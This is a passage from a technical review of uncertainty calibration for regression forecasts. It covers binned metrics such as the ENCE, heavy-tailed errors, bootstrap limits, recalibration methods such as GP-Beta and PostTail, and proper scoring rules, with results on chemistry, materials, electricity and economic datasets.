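The z-variance error (ZVE), which is based on the variance of the z-scores in each bin, also grows with √N. On QM9 it grew linearly with √N over the whole range, because a large error adds less to the score when its error bar is also large. Pernot repeated the comparison on two materials datasets, whose error bars came from recalibrated random forests.

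| Dataset | Cases | ENCE intercept (target 0) | ZVE intercept (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 13,885 | 1.9% ± 0.3 | 1.027 ± 0.004 |
| Diffusion | 2,040 | 6% ± 1 | 1.11 ± 0.04 |
| Perovskites | 3,836 | 7.1% ± 0.6 | 1.11 ± 0.02 |

All six intercepts differ significantly from their targets. Before recalibration, the ENCE was about 30% for Diffusion and 25% for Perovskites, so recalibration removed most of the miscalibration.

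The intercept is better for testing whether error bars are calibrated than for measuring how far off they are. When the error bars are 5% too wide, as in the middle row of the earlier table, the true gap is 4.8%, but a line fitted between 20 and 150 bins has an intercept of only about 2.4%. The intercept is too low because the score isn't linear in √N when bias and noise are of similar size. Its confidence interval is also probably too narrow, because an ordinary line fit treats the scores as independent although they all come from the same errors.

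For classifiers, *V-ECE* (2026) avoids the problem by using separate data to estimate whether each forecast is too high or too low. Gaps that arise by chance in the test data then keep their signs and can cancel out.

### Ties after isotonic recalibration

The isotonic regression that Busk and colleagues used on QM9 produces a step function, so it gave many molecules identical error bars. Pernot (2023), in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*, counted 138 distinct values among the 13,885 molecules. About 1,500 molecules shared the most common value.

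Bins with equal numbers of cases have to split such groups. The order of the molecules in the data file can then determine which errors go into which bin. In the worst case, where each group is sorted by error size, the ENCE rises from 6.3% to 33% with 50 bins and from 5% to 13% with 15, even though the predictions and error bars are unchanged.

Random shuffling is a more realistic test. It moved the 50-bin score by only about 0.4 points, but that was enough to affect the intercept test. The original order failed, while about 8% of 250 random orders passed using the ENCE and 34% using the ZVE. Pernot suggests reporting how much the score varies between orders, or using centred isotonic regression, a variant without flat steps. Another option is to keep tied cases in the same bin and accept bins of unequal size.

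### Two averages that should agree

Heavy tails also cause trouble when there are no bins. Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, compared two checks that pool all cases. The first is the relative calibration error (RCE), which is the ENCE's gap without the absolute value:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{\mathrm{RMV}-\mathrm{RMSE}}{\mathrm{RMV}}.$$

The first statistic should be 0, and a positive value means that the error bars are too wide. The second, the mean squared z-score, should be 1. Pernot applied both to nine published datasets of chemical and materials properties with recalibrated error bars.

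The confidence intervals came from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws samples of the same size from the test cases, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. A dataset passes if its 95% interval contains the target.

| Dataset and model | RCE | 95% interval | Mean squared z-score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random forest | 0.019 | −0.021 to 0.055 | 0.96 | 0.87 to 1.11 |
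| Perovskites, random forest | −0.039 | −0.106 to 0.020 | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.999 (fail) |
| Diffusion, linear regression | −0.008 | −0.054 to 0.040 | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.20 (fail) |
| Perovskites, linear regression | 0.055 | −0.003 to 0.12 | 1.23 | 1.16 to 1.30 (fail) |
| Diffusion, Gaussian process | 0.099 | 0.057 to 0.14 (fail) | 0.85 | 0.78 to 0.93 (fail) |
| Perovskites, Gaussian process | 0.092 | 0.001 to 0.16 (fail) | 0.98 | 0.85 to 1.15 |
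| QM9, network ensemble | −0.26 | −0.68 to −0.001 (fail) | 0.97 | 0.94 to 1.01 |
| logP, network, 10,000 training molecules | 0.046 | 0.008 to 0.077 (fail) | 0.93 | 0.87 to 0.99 (fail) |
| logP, network, 150,000 training molecules | −0.013 | −0.072 to 0.027 | 0.97 | 0.90 to 1.08 |

The verdicts from the RCE and the z-scores conflict in five of the nine cases. For linear regression on Perovskites, the error bars are about 6% too wide according to the RCE but about 11% too narrow according to the z-scores.

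Pernot attributes the conflicts mainly to extreme values. A few huge error bars can dominate the mean variance, but they have little effect on the mean squared z-score, because dividing by a huge error bar makes a z-score small. To test this, Pernot gradually removed the cases with the largest error bars. The RCE usually changed more than the mean squared z-score. Removing the top 5% brought the two checks closer together for QM9 and both linear regressions. It didn't help with the other two conflicts, where the errors themselves had very heavy tails.

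But some of the disagreement may be real miscalibration. The two checks are guaranteed to agree only if the error bars are right at every size. The swapped error bars in the previous section pass the first check and fail the second, even though no group has heavy tails. All nine datasets also failed a version of the zero-bin test in Pernot (2024), *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, so their error bars were probably wrong in ways that varied with size.

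Simulations avoid this ambiguity because the error bars are correct by design. For each setting, Pernot generated 1,000 calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases each, and about 95% of the datasets should pass a reliable check. When the errors were normal relative to their error bars, about 95% passed the z-score check, no matter how unevenly the error bars varied, but fewer than 80% passed the RCE check in the most uneven setting. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution relative to their error bars, both checks became unreliable below six degrees of freedom. At 2.1 degrees of freedom, only about 65% of the datasets passed each check.

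Jacobs and colleagues published 33 more datasets of materials properties, and Pernot added them to the study. The two checks agreed on only 14 of them. In one dataset of elastic properties, five extreme errors among 5,905 cases raised the mean squared z-score to about 820. The dataset still passed because the bootstrap interval was so wide. STD scaling is just as sensitive to extreme errors, and would make every error bar in that dataset about 29 times as wide.

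### Why bootstrap intervals fail

The bootstrap can only redraw errors that are already in the test set, so drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't make up for rare large errors that the test set missed. Suppose errors normally have a variance of 1, but one case in 10,000 has an error of 100. The true mean squared error is then about 2, half of it from the rare cases. A test set of 5,000 has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, its mean squared error is about 1, and the bootstrap interval runs from roughly 0.96 to 1.04, far below the true value.

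A better resampling method can't fully solve this. *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (2025) cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage which essentially rules out useful confidence intervals for a mean without assumptions about the distribution. Those assumptions must limit how much a rare, unseen value could affect the mean. In classification, this limit already exists because every outcome is 0 or 1.

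Coverage has the same advantage, since each outcome counts only as inside or outside its interval. In *On the good reliability of an interval-based metric to validate prediction uncertainty*, Pernot (2024) therefore tested the same 33 datasets by measuring the share of errors within 1.96 stated standard deviations. This share is 95% for a normal distribution and within half a percentage point of 95% for Student's t distributions with the same variance and more than three degrees of freedom. Pernot judged 23 datasets testable this way, compared with 17 for the mean squared z-score. Of those 23, 18 passed, and the five that failed had coverage of at most 97%. The other ten datasets had tails too heavy for either check.

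This check works only near the 95% level, where the curves for different tail shapes cross. At one standard deviation, all 33 datasets had more coverage than a normal distribution would give. Counting misses also ignores their size, so an error of 30 standard deviations counts the same as one of 3. That makes the check stable, but it could hide the errors that matter most to a user.

### Simulating the score of a calibrated model

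Wibbeke and colleagues point out that zero is often the only fixed reference point for a calibration metric, which makes any other value hard to interpret. A simulation can provide a more realistic reference point.

1. Keep the stated standard deviations of the test set and the same bins.
2. Replace each error with a simulated one, its stated standard deviation times a random draw from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
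3. Calculate the score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and average the results.

Rasmussen and colleagues used this method with normal draws to compute their reference values in the previous section. Pernot applied it to the ENCE with 20 bins, using draws from both a normal distribution and a Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom. The table shows four of the nine datasets.

| Dataset and model | Observed ENCE | 95% bootstrap interval | Calibrated, normal errors | Calibrated, Student's t errors |
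|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, random forest | 12.5% | 8.4% to 15.3% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
| Diffusion, linear regression | 9.7% | 7.4% to 10.1% | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| QM9, network ensemble | 6.6% | 4.5% to 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| logP, network, 150,000 training molecules | 12.0% | 8.2% to 14.0% | 3.6% | 5.4% |

Whether linear regression passes the calibration test on the Diffusion dataset depends on the assumed distribution. The interval excludes the reference value for a normal distribution but contains the one for a Student's t distribution. The z-scores for this dataset are close to normal, so linear regression probably fails the test. For seven or eight of the nine datasets, however, the z-scores are clearly not normal.

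Pernot concludes that simulated reference values for the ENCE are unreliable when the shape of the error distribution is unknown, and recommends the zero-bin method instead. This conclusion seems too strict for these data, since eight of the nine datasets fail with either shape. Trying several plausible shapes gives a range of reference values, and the verdict is in doubt only if the observed score is near that range. The model's z-scores are a reasonable guide to the shape, although a sample of them may lack the rarest errors.

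Researchers also disagree about which interval to use. Rasmussen and colleagues check whether the observed score lies within the spread of the simulated ones, as in an ordinary significance test. Pernot objects that this spread depends heavily on the assumed shape, and uses the bootstrap interval of the observed score instead. But the bootstrap is itself biased for the ENCE, because resampling adds more noise to each bin and the absolute value turns that noise into a higher score. Across the nine datasets, the resampled scores were on average 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points above the original ones.

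### What to report with a score

An ENCE of 5% can mean near-perfect calibration on a few thousand cases or a clear fault on a million. For QM9, a more informative report would give an ENCE of 6.6% for 13,885 molecules in 20 equal-count bins, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 4.5% to 8.5%. It would also state that calibrated error bars would score 2.6% with normal errors and 3.8% with heavier-tailed errors, so that readers can see that the score is above the noise and by roughly how much.

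The description of the bins should also state how ties are handled and whether the formula compares standard deviations or variances. Pernot advises comparing the ENCE of different models only on datasets of the same size and with the same bins. If the squared z-scores are very skewed, the interval is doubtful, and the largest z-scores should be listed separately.

The number of cases per bin matters when interpreting a passed check as well as a failed one. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) divided a weather model's forecasts into three bins by predicted standard deviation, and the coverage check passed in all three. With about 122 cases per bin, the measured coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points from chance alone, so the check could easily miss a true coverage of 87% in one of the bins.

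## Calibration within groups of forecasts, inputs and outcomes

The ENCE groups cases by predicted standard deviation. Grouping them by the whole forecast, the inputs, the outcome or the date reveals other errors that cancel out in the pooled data. Most of these groupings have recalibration methods designed to remove such errors, but these methods need either more data than a single recalibration map does or an assumption that makes up for the missing data.

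### A different map for each forecast

A single map can't repair the swapped error bars, which are three times too wide for quiet cases and three times too narrow for noisy ones. The method of Song and colleagues, called GP-Beta, chooses a separate map for each forecast based on its mean and standard deviation. The maps have three parameters:

$$R(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ln p \,-\, b\ln(1-p) \,+\, c)}}.$$

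The forecast is unchanged when a = b = 1 and c = 0. Raising a and b together narrows it, lowering them widens it, unequal values skew it, and a positive c moves it towards lower outcomes. For the swapped error bars, setting a and b to about 3.3 would nearly correct the quiet cases, and setting them to about 0.25 would roughly correct the noisy ones, though less accurately in the tails.

One outcome per forecast is not enough to estimate the three parameters a, b and c, so Song and colleagues model them as a Gaussian process that varies smoothly with the predicted mean and standard deviation. The exact calculation is intractable, so they approximate it using 8 to 64 representative forecasts.

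The first test used 360 simulated points, half scattered around a rising line and half around a flat one. An ordinary linear regression runs between the two lines and is close to calibrated on average, so a single recalibration map barely changes it. GP-Beta recovered the two peaks where the lines are far apart. The table shows the log score (lower is better) from later tests on real datasets, with 32 representative forecasts.

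| Dataset | Cases | Linear regression | With GP-Beta | Dropout network | With GP-Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 442 | 5.37 | 5.39 | 7.30 | 5.42 |
| Boston housing | 506 | 3.04 | 2.85 | 2.78 | 2.72 |
| Forest fires | 517 | 1.94 | 3.29 | 7.49 | 1.64 |
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 3.76 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.16 |
| Airfoil noise | 1,503 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 5.96 | 3.77 |
| Energy use | 19,735 | 5.94 | 5.44 | 18.09 | 5.22 |

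The largest gains were for networks that performed poorly before recalibration. On the airfoil data, the network's mean squared error also fell from 1,032 to 63, so the maps corrected the predictions as well as the error bars. The gains for linear regression were mostly small, and the score on forest fires got much worse. That score would have improved to 1.81 with 16 representative forecasts instead of 32, which suggests the fit is unstable on a few hundred cases. Song and colleagues trained the models and the maps on the same data, which may have contributed.

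GP-Beta needs normal forecasts as input, and the distribution it outputs has no simple formula. *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection* (2022) describes variants that output a normal or a Cauchy distribution directly. The Cauchy version suits heavy-tailed errors.

### Predicting the outcome from the forecast

Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, replace the map with a second model trained to predict the distribution of outcomes from the original forecast.

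1. Describe each forecast in the calibration set by its nine quantiles at the levels 0.1 to 0.9.
2. Build a small neural network that takes these nine numbers and a level τ, and returns an estimate of the outcome's τ-quantile.
3. Train it to minimise the check score. At level 0.9, an outcome above the estimated quantile costs 0.9 per unit of distance and one below it costs 0.1, so the average cost is lowest when the quantile is right.
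4. For a new case, replace the forecast's quantiles with the network's.

This works for forecasts of any shape and needs only a few lines of code. Kuleshov and Deshpande prove that the calibration error vanishes as the calibration set grows, provided that the network learns the distribution of outcomes for each forecast. Learning this distribution is the hard part of auto-calibration, so the proof gives little assurance for the 500 or fewer cases they used.

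They tested the method on eight small datasets, measuring the check score and the average absolute error of the central prediction. With Bayesian linear regression as the starting model, the most striking result was on the yacht data, where the check score fell from 2.43 to 0.35, compared with 1.27 for GP-Beta and 2.37 for a single map. The average error of the central prediction also fell, from 6.17 to 0.90. The second network had evidently learned a curve that a straight line can't fit, so much of the gain came from better accuracy. On five of the other datasets, the check score improved by 6% or less.

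Kuleshov and Deshpande report that their method was never worse than the earlier ones, but their table has exceptions. For dropout networks on the cpu data, it scored 31.3, which is worse than the single map's 28.6. They also did not measure calibration separately from accuracy for the regression forecasts.

### Consistency and adaptivity

A forecast can be right on average for everyone who receives the same error bar and still be wrong for a recognisable kind of case. Pernot therefore distinguishes two goals. Consistency means that the error bars are right within groups formed by predicted uncertainty, which is what the ENCE and variance calibration examine. Adaptivity means that they are right within groups formed by an input feature X. In terms of z-scores, which should have a variance of 1, adaptivity requires

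$$\mathrm{Var}(Z \mid X = x) = 1 \quad \text{for every } x.$$

One of Pernot's simulated datasets shows the difference between consistency and adaptivity. It has 5,000 cases, and the true standard deviation of the errors grows with the size of the outcome, which depends on a single input. Pernot replaced the correct error bars with a constant, their root mean square, and the z-scores still had a variance of 1.00. The forecasts are consistent because all cases have the same error bar and so form one group, but they are not adaptive.

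Suppose the quiet cases are summer days and the noisy ones winter days, and every forecast has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24. Over the year the z-scores have a variance of 1, which hides a variance of 0.2 in summer and 1.8 in winter. Sorting the forecasts by season reveals the difference, but sorting by error bar can't, because the error bars are all the same size.

If the predictions are unbiased and the error bars are right for every combination of input values, the forecasts are also consistent, because a model computes its error bars from the inputs. Checking one feature at a time does not guarantee consistency. A test of adaptivity needs the inputs, but published datasets often contain only predictions, errors and error bars. Pernot suggests grouping by the predicted value when the inputs are missing, with some caveats.

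### Calibration at every single input

The strictest form of adaptivity requires PIT values to be uniform at each individual input. Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) call this individual calibration in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*. A forecaster that always gives the same forecast for the same input can satisfy it only by forecasting the true distribution at every input.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no finite dataset can verify calibration at every input if inputs never repeat exactly. A comparison of two worlds shows why. In the first, each day's temperature is a random draw from the forecast distribution, so the forecasts are perfect. In the second, the draws were all made in advance, one for each possible input, so the temperature is a fixed function of the input. A test set that contains each input once looks the same in both worlds, so any test will accept the forecasts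 about equally often in each. But in the second world, the PIT value at a given input is always the same number. The average distance between its distribution function and that of a uniform variable is therefore at least a quarter, so calibration fails at every input.

One solution is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions, but this becomes less useful as the number of inputs grows. Zhao and colleagues instead make the forecast random. Suppose a certain kind of day always reaches 20 degrees. Each time, the forecaster draws a number r uniformly between 0 and 1 and issues a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, positioned so that its r-quantile is 20 degrees. If r is 0.16, the curve is centred at 22 degrees, and if r is 0.84, at 18. The PIT value equals r, so it is uniform for this kind of day, and no group of days has a systematic error.

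A single outcome per input is enough to check this, because r is known and the PIT value should be close to it. Zhao and colleagues train a network to minimize the average gap between the two. They add the log score to the training objective because very wide, randomly placed forecasts could make the gap small for any outcome.

Individual calibration is less informative for random forecasts than for ordinary ones. Averaging the random forecasts in the example gives a normal distribution centred at 20, whose PIT value is always 0.5, so the average is not individually calibrated. The condition also requires very wide forecasts when outcomes are noisy. If the temperature varies around 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, keeping the PIT value within 0.04 of r for a typical error requires a forecast with a standard deviation of about 20, whose centre also varies randomly by about 20 degrees.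 Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend the method when the uncertainty comes mostly from the model rather than from noise in the outcomes.

They tested it by predicting crime rates from neighbourhood characteristics. Giving more weight to the gap improved calibration in the worst-calibrated fifth of the test data but made the forecasts less sharp. Recalibrating with a single map improved calibration on average but not in the worst group. They also looked for the worst-calibrated group among those above or below the median of one or two features. With 100 features there are 20,000 such groups, so some would look badly calibrated by chance even if the forecasts were perfect.

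In a second test, a simulated bank approved loans using predicted creditworthiness. When customers applied at random, the randomised forecasts earned the bank less than ordinary ones. When customers applied only if they expected the bank to overrate them, the randomised forecasts did much better, because customers could no longer rely on a systematic error.

### The trap in selecting cases by outcome

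Checking coverage only in cases selected by their outcome can mislead even if the forecast is perfect. A power trader might do this for negative prices, or a flood engineer for high water, because those are the outcomes they care about.

Suppose the forecast is always a normal distribution with mean 20 degrees and standard deviation 2, and temperatures do follow that distribution. About 16% of days are warmer than 22 degrees. All of these have PIT values above 0.84, so none of them falls below its predicted median. The central 90% interval ends at 23.3 degrees and contains only 68% of them. The forecast looks far too cold and overconfident on these days, but only because we selected them by their outcome, which was unknown when the forecast was made. Grouping by forecast or by input doesn't cause this problem because both are known in advance.

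The conditional PIT value avoids the trap by comparing the outcome only with the part of the forecast that lies in the selected range. For a range from a to b it is

$$\frac{F(y)-F(a)}{F(b)-F(a)}.$$

A reading of 23 degrees has an ordinary PIT value of 0.933. Given that the day is warmer than 22 degrees, its conditional PIT value is (0.933 − 0.841)/(1 − 0.841), or 0.58, so the reading is unremarkable for a day above 22 degrees. If the forecasts are correct, the conditional PIT values of such days are uniform, even when the forecasts differ from day to day.

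Uniform values show only that the forecasts have the right shape within the range. A forecaster who gives hot days a 1% chance instead of 16% can still correctly describe how hot those days are. Wessel and Allen, in *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration*, therefore also require the average forecast probability of the range to match how often outcomes fall in it. Auto-calibrated forecasts meet both conditions, but forecasts that are only probabilistically calibrated may fail them.

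### Recalibrating each range of outcomes

Wessel and Allen's method corrects the shape and the frequency separately.

1. Divide the outcome scale into ranges.
2. For each range, take the calibration cases whose outcomes fell there, compute their conditional PIT values, and fit a quantile recalibration map to them.
3. Multiply each forecast's probability for a range by a constant that belongs to that range, then divide by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.
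4. Choose the constants so that the average probability of each range matches its observed frequency. Starting from 1, multiply each constant by the ratio of observed frequency to average probability, and repeat until nothing changes.
5. Join the corrected pieces into one distribution.

If the constant for negative prices is 2 and the others are 1, a 10% forecast of a negative price becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. The forecasts match the observed frequencies only on average, so forecasts of 10% and 50% could still be wrong in opposite directions.

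Wessel and Allen tested the method on ten benchmark datasets, using five ranges that each hold a fifth of the outcomes. The table shows the coverage calibration error of the conditional PIT values, averaged over the five ranges, for Bayesian linear regression on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Original | Single map | Kuleshov and Deshpande | Separate ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 0.497 | 0.502 | 0.011 | 0.001 |
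| Protein structure | 0.445 | 0.328 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Elevators | 0.266 | 0.191 | 0.138 | 0.002 |
| Kinematics | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

For superconductors, the single map had an error of 0.0004 over all cases but 0.502 within the ranges. One likely reason is that the outcome, the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting, can't be negative, but a bell curve gives some probability to negative values. For kinematics, only the single map's error is larger than chance would produce with about 410 test cases per range.

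Correcting each range separately makes overall calibration somewhat worse. On the superconductor data, the error over all cases was 0.0047, compared with 0.0004 for the single map. Applying a single map afterwards reduced it to 0.0003 and raised the error within the ranges only to 0.0035. These tests used the same ranges for fitting and evaluation, which favours the method, although Wessel and Allen report that the improvement carries over to other ranges. The results were similar when they fitted the corrections on held-out data instead of the training data.

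The German electricity forecasts are a harder test because about 2% of hours have negative prices, so a 182-day calibration window contains fewer than 90 such hours. The last column gives the predicted number of negative hours divided by the actual number.

| Recalibration | Error, all prices | Error within negative prices | CRPS | Predicted / actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0009 | 0.0611 | 2.65 | 0.94 |
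| Single map | 0.0008 | 0.0636 | 2.67 | 0.97 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande | 0.0006 | 0.1290 | 2.78 | 1.14 |
| Separate ranges | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | 2.70 | 1.05 |

The original forecasts predicted negative prices about as often as they occurred but made them too extreme. Using separate ranges removed more than 90% of that error but made the CRPS 2% worse than that of the original forecasts. The remaining error of 0.0051 could be chance, because in 2020 alone there were about 300 hours with negative prices, which would put the noise floor at 0.0055 if the hours were independent.

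Kuleshov and Deshpande's method is meant to achieve auto-calibration, which would have made the error for negative prices zero apart from noise. The method doubled that error, so it can't have achieved auto-calibration here.

### Calibration above a threshold

Sometimes a single threshold matters, such as the capacity of a power line. For such cases, Shahroudi and Kull (2026) propose PostTail in *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold*. PostTail keeps the shape of the forecast below the threshold and fits two maps. The first corrects the forecast probability of exceeding the threshold, using the same three-parameter curve as GP-Beta. This correction depends on the forecast, so unlike Wessel and Allen's constants, it can raise low probabilities and lower high ones. The second map corrects the conditional PIT values above the threshold. Because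 few cases exceed the threshold, PostTail moves these values only 90% of the way from their original values to those given by the fitted map.

In one simulation, Shahroudi and Kull built forecasts for two kinds of cases so that the forecast errors cancel in the pooled PIT values, which leaves a single map with nothing to correct. Above the threshold, the average gap between the actual and ideal calibration curves was 6.5 percentage points with the single map and 3.6 with PostTail.

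They also trained neural networks on eight benchmark datasets and set the threshold at the 0.9 quantile of the training outcomes. For networks trained on the CRPS, the average gap was 17.4 points before recalibration, 16.5 with a single map and 13.6 with PostTail. Across all the networks they trained, PostTail had a smaller gap than the single map in 80 of 120 comparisons. The single map had a smaller average gap over all outcomes, which it is designed to reduce, at 3.5 points compared with 4.6 for PostTail.

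Much of the 13.6-point gap may be noise. Boston housing has 506 cases, so a test set of 10% has about 51, of which about five exceed the threshold. With five cases, even perfect forecasts would have an expected gap of about 14 points. In simulations with very few exceedances, maps fitted without a pull towards no change could make calibration worse. Shahroudi and Kull found that strengthening this pull when there are fewer cases prevents most of the harm.

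### Maps that change over time

Calibration errors can also cancel out across periods. If forecasts are too narrow in turbulent years and too wide in calm ones, the PIT values over all years may be nearly uniform, and a recalibration map fitted to them would barely change the forecasts. Wu and Griffin address this in economic forecasting by updating the map after every observation.

Their simpler version computes each new outcome's PIT value and moves the map's parameters a little in the direction that would have improved the latest log score. Part of the adjustment is permanent and part fades, so the map can follow lasting and passing changes. Since they don't know how fast the map should adapt, they run five copies, from one that never adapts to one that adapts quickly, and weight them by recent performance.

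This version reacts only after errors have appeared. The other version adds a small neural network that uses the shape of the current forecast, such as its width, skewness and tails, to make a first correction before the outcome is known. If unusually wide forecasts have been too wide in the past, the network can narrow the next one.

Wu and Griffin compared both versions with a regularly refitted map that gives equal weight to all past data. They simulated 2,001 periods ten times for each of seven faults. For four of the faults, the table shows the change in log score per period relative to the refitted map when the map is a beta distribution. Positive numbers are improvements.

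| Fault in the forecasts | Adapting map | Adapting map with network |
|---|---|---|
| Always too narrow | −0.021 | −0.016 |
| Always biased | −0.015 | −0.015 |
| Too wide, by a varying amount | −0.016 | +0.059 |
| Switching between narrow and wide | +0.091 | +0.118 |

When the fault is constant, the refitted map becomes more precise over time, while an adapting map keeps adjusting to noise. The adapting map on its own performed best only in the last row, where the two kinds of error cancel over time. In that simulation, the version with the network gained about 0.2 in the first period after a switch to wide forecasts, while the other maps gained almost nothing for at least 30 periods. Adapting maps also sometimes made the recalibrated values correlated from one period to the next, even when their overall distribution was uniform, because each correction depends on earlier PIT values.

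The gains on real data were smaller. For monthly returns of nine currencies against the US dollar, a weighted combination of 32 models was already close to calibrated. No method significantly improved its log score, and some made it significantly worse. Combining the models differently gave intervals that were too wide, and the adapting beta maps then improved the log score by up to 0.05 per month for the euro, the Swiss franc and the yen.

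Forecasts of US inflation from 1961 to 2014 were clearly miscalibrated, since they tended to be too high. After recalibration with any of the maps, the PIT values passed the tests of uniformity. The refitted beta map had the best average log score, which suggests that the bias was fairly constant. The adapting beta map did better on a score that rewards narrow 95% intervals and penalises outcomes that fall outside them, improving it by about 9%. A more flexible map with 13 parameters, refitted in the same way on at most 150 past quarters, had a worse log score than the original forecasts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

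## Proper scoring rules and the disagreement between metrics

For the US inflation forecasts, one recalibration map had the best log score and another did better on a score for 95% intervals. Both scores are proper scoring rules, which assess calibration and information together, but they give weight to different parts of the distribution. Calibration metrics such as the ENCE leave out some of what the scores measure, so they can disagree with the scores and with each other. Two research groups that compared such metrics directly recommend different ones.

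### Four scores for the same forecast

A scoring rule gives a forecast P a penalty S(P, y) when the outcome is y. Lower is better here, although some papers reverse the sign. Write S(P, Q) for the average penalty when outcomes follow a distribution Q. As Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain, a rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q) \quad \text{for every } P \text{ and } Q.$$

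A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome follows a distribution Q can't lower the expected penalty by stating anything other than Q. It is strictly proper if every other forecast has a higher expected penalty. Brier introduced the first such rule in 1950, to stop forecasters from gaming their scores. For a forecast probability p and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the Brier score is (p − y)².

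Four rules are common for real-valued outcomes. The log score, −log f(y), depends only on the predicted density at the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared distance between the predicted distribution function and a step at the outcome:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

The symbol **1** stands for 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The pinball score, which is the check score of the previous section, applies to a single predicted quantile q at level τ:

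$$(\mathbf{1}\{y \le q\} - \tau)(q - y).$$

The interval score applies to a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α. It adds a penalty for misses to the width:

$$(u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The table gives all four for the forecast of 20 degrees, give or take 2.

| Score | Unit | Reading of 23 °C | Reading of 24 °C |
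|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | nats | 2.74 | 3.61 |
| CRPS | °C | 1.99 | 2.91 |
| Pinball score, 0.9 quantile | °C | 0.39 | 1.29 |
| Interval score, 90% interval | °C | 6.58 | 20.79 |

A reading of 23 degrees is just inside the 90% interval, so its interval score is the interval's width. A reading of 24 degrees is 0.71 degrees outside, which adds a penalty of 20 per degree to the width.

The scores are closely related. The CRPS is the Brier score for "no higher than x", added up over every threshold x, and it is also twice the average pinball score over all levels. For a prediction without any spread it reduces to the absolute error. For a normal forecast with z-score z it is

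$$\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1) + 2\varphi(z) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right],$$

where Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. Wibbeke and colleagues print this formula with the sign reversed, which would make the best forecasts look worst.

Converting the temperatures to Fahrenheit multiplies the last three scores by 1.8 and adds 0.59 to every log score. The log score is also much more sensitive to outliers than the CRPS. An outcome ten stated standard deviations from the mean has a log score 50 nats higher than one at the mean, while the CRPS grows only in proportion to the distance.

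Under a proper scoring rule, the true distribution has the best expected score, but another forecast can still beat it by chance on a finite test set. The pinball and interval scores also assess only the quantiles they use. Two forecasts with the same 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles get the same 90% interval score, whatever their shape between those quantiles.

### Splitting a score into miscalibration and information

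Even the true distribution Q has a positive expected CRPS, because outcomes are uncertain. Waghmare and Ziegel call this unavoidable score, S(Q, Q), the entropy, and they call the increase in expected score from forecasting P instead of Q the divergence.

For a whole test set, Murphy proposed a three-part split of the Brier score in 1973:

$$\text{score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

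Uncertainty is the score of a forecast that always states the overall frequency. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score if we recalibrated them perfectly, and miscalibration is how much the recalibration would lower their own score. If every forecast in the earlier example of 100 days in three bins equals its bin's average forecast, the Brier score is 0.011 − 0.051 + 0.218 = 0.178. Miscalibration contributes only 0.011, although the gap in the highest bin was 20 percentage points.

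The same method works for the CRPS. The next table shows the results for the four forecasts of the quiet and noisy cases, all of which have perfect pooled coverage. The uncertainty is 1.195 for each forecast.

| Forecast | CRPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.128 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Blended | 1.147 | 0.019 | 0.067 |
| Constant | 1.195 | 0 | 0 |
| Swapped, recalibrated | 1.392 | 0.264 | 0.067 |

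The blended forecast was sharper than the correct one, but its CRPS was worse, as it must be under a proper scoring rule. The swapped forecast had as much discrimination as the correct one because its error bars separated the two groups, although in the wrong order. Quantile recalibration took its coverage from badly wrong to perfect but barely changed its CRPS, which was 1.395 beforehand.

These numbers are easy to compute because the true distributions are known. With real data, perfect recalibration would mean replacing each forecast with the distribution of outcomes among identical forecasts. If no forecast ever repeats, that distribution puts all its probability on the one observed outcome, so its CRPS is zero and the whole score counts as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, avoid this with isotonic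 distributional regression, which estimates the recalibrated distributions by assuming that forecasts of higher values go with higher outcomes. This method guarantees that all three parts of the score are non-negative.

Arnold and colleagues also discuss decomposing the Brier score at each threshold, or the pinball score at each quantile level, and summing the results. These versions measure miscalibration one threshold or quantile at a time, so they test a weaker definition of calibration. Resin and colleagues point out that the choice of definition directly affects both the estimated calibration error and the other components of the score. A paper that reports a miscalibration component therefore needs to name the decomposition it used.

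### Why a 10% error hardly changes the score

Suppose a normal forecast has the right mean but the wrong standard deviation. The table shows how much its expected scores exceed those of the true distribution, and its expected ENCE, ignoring noise.

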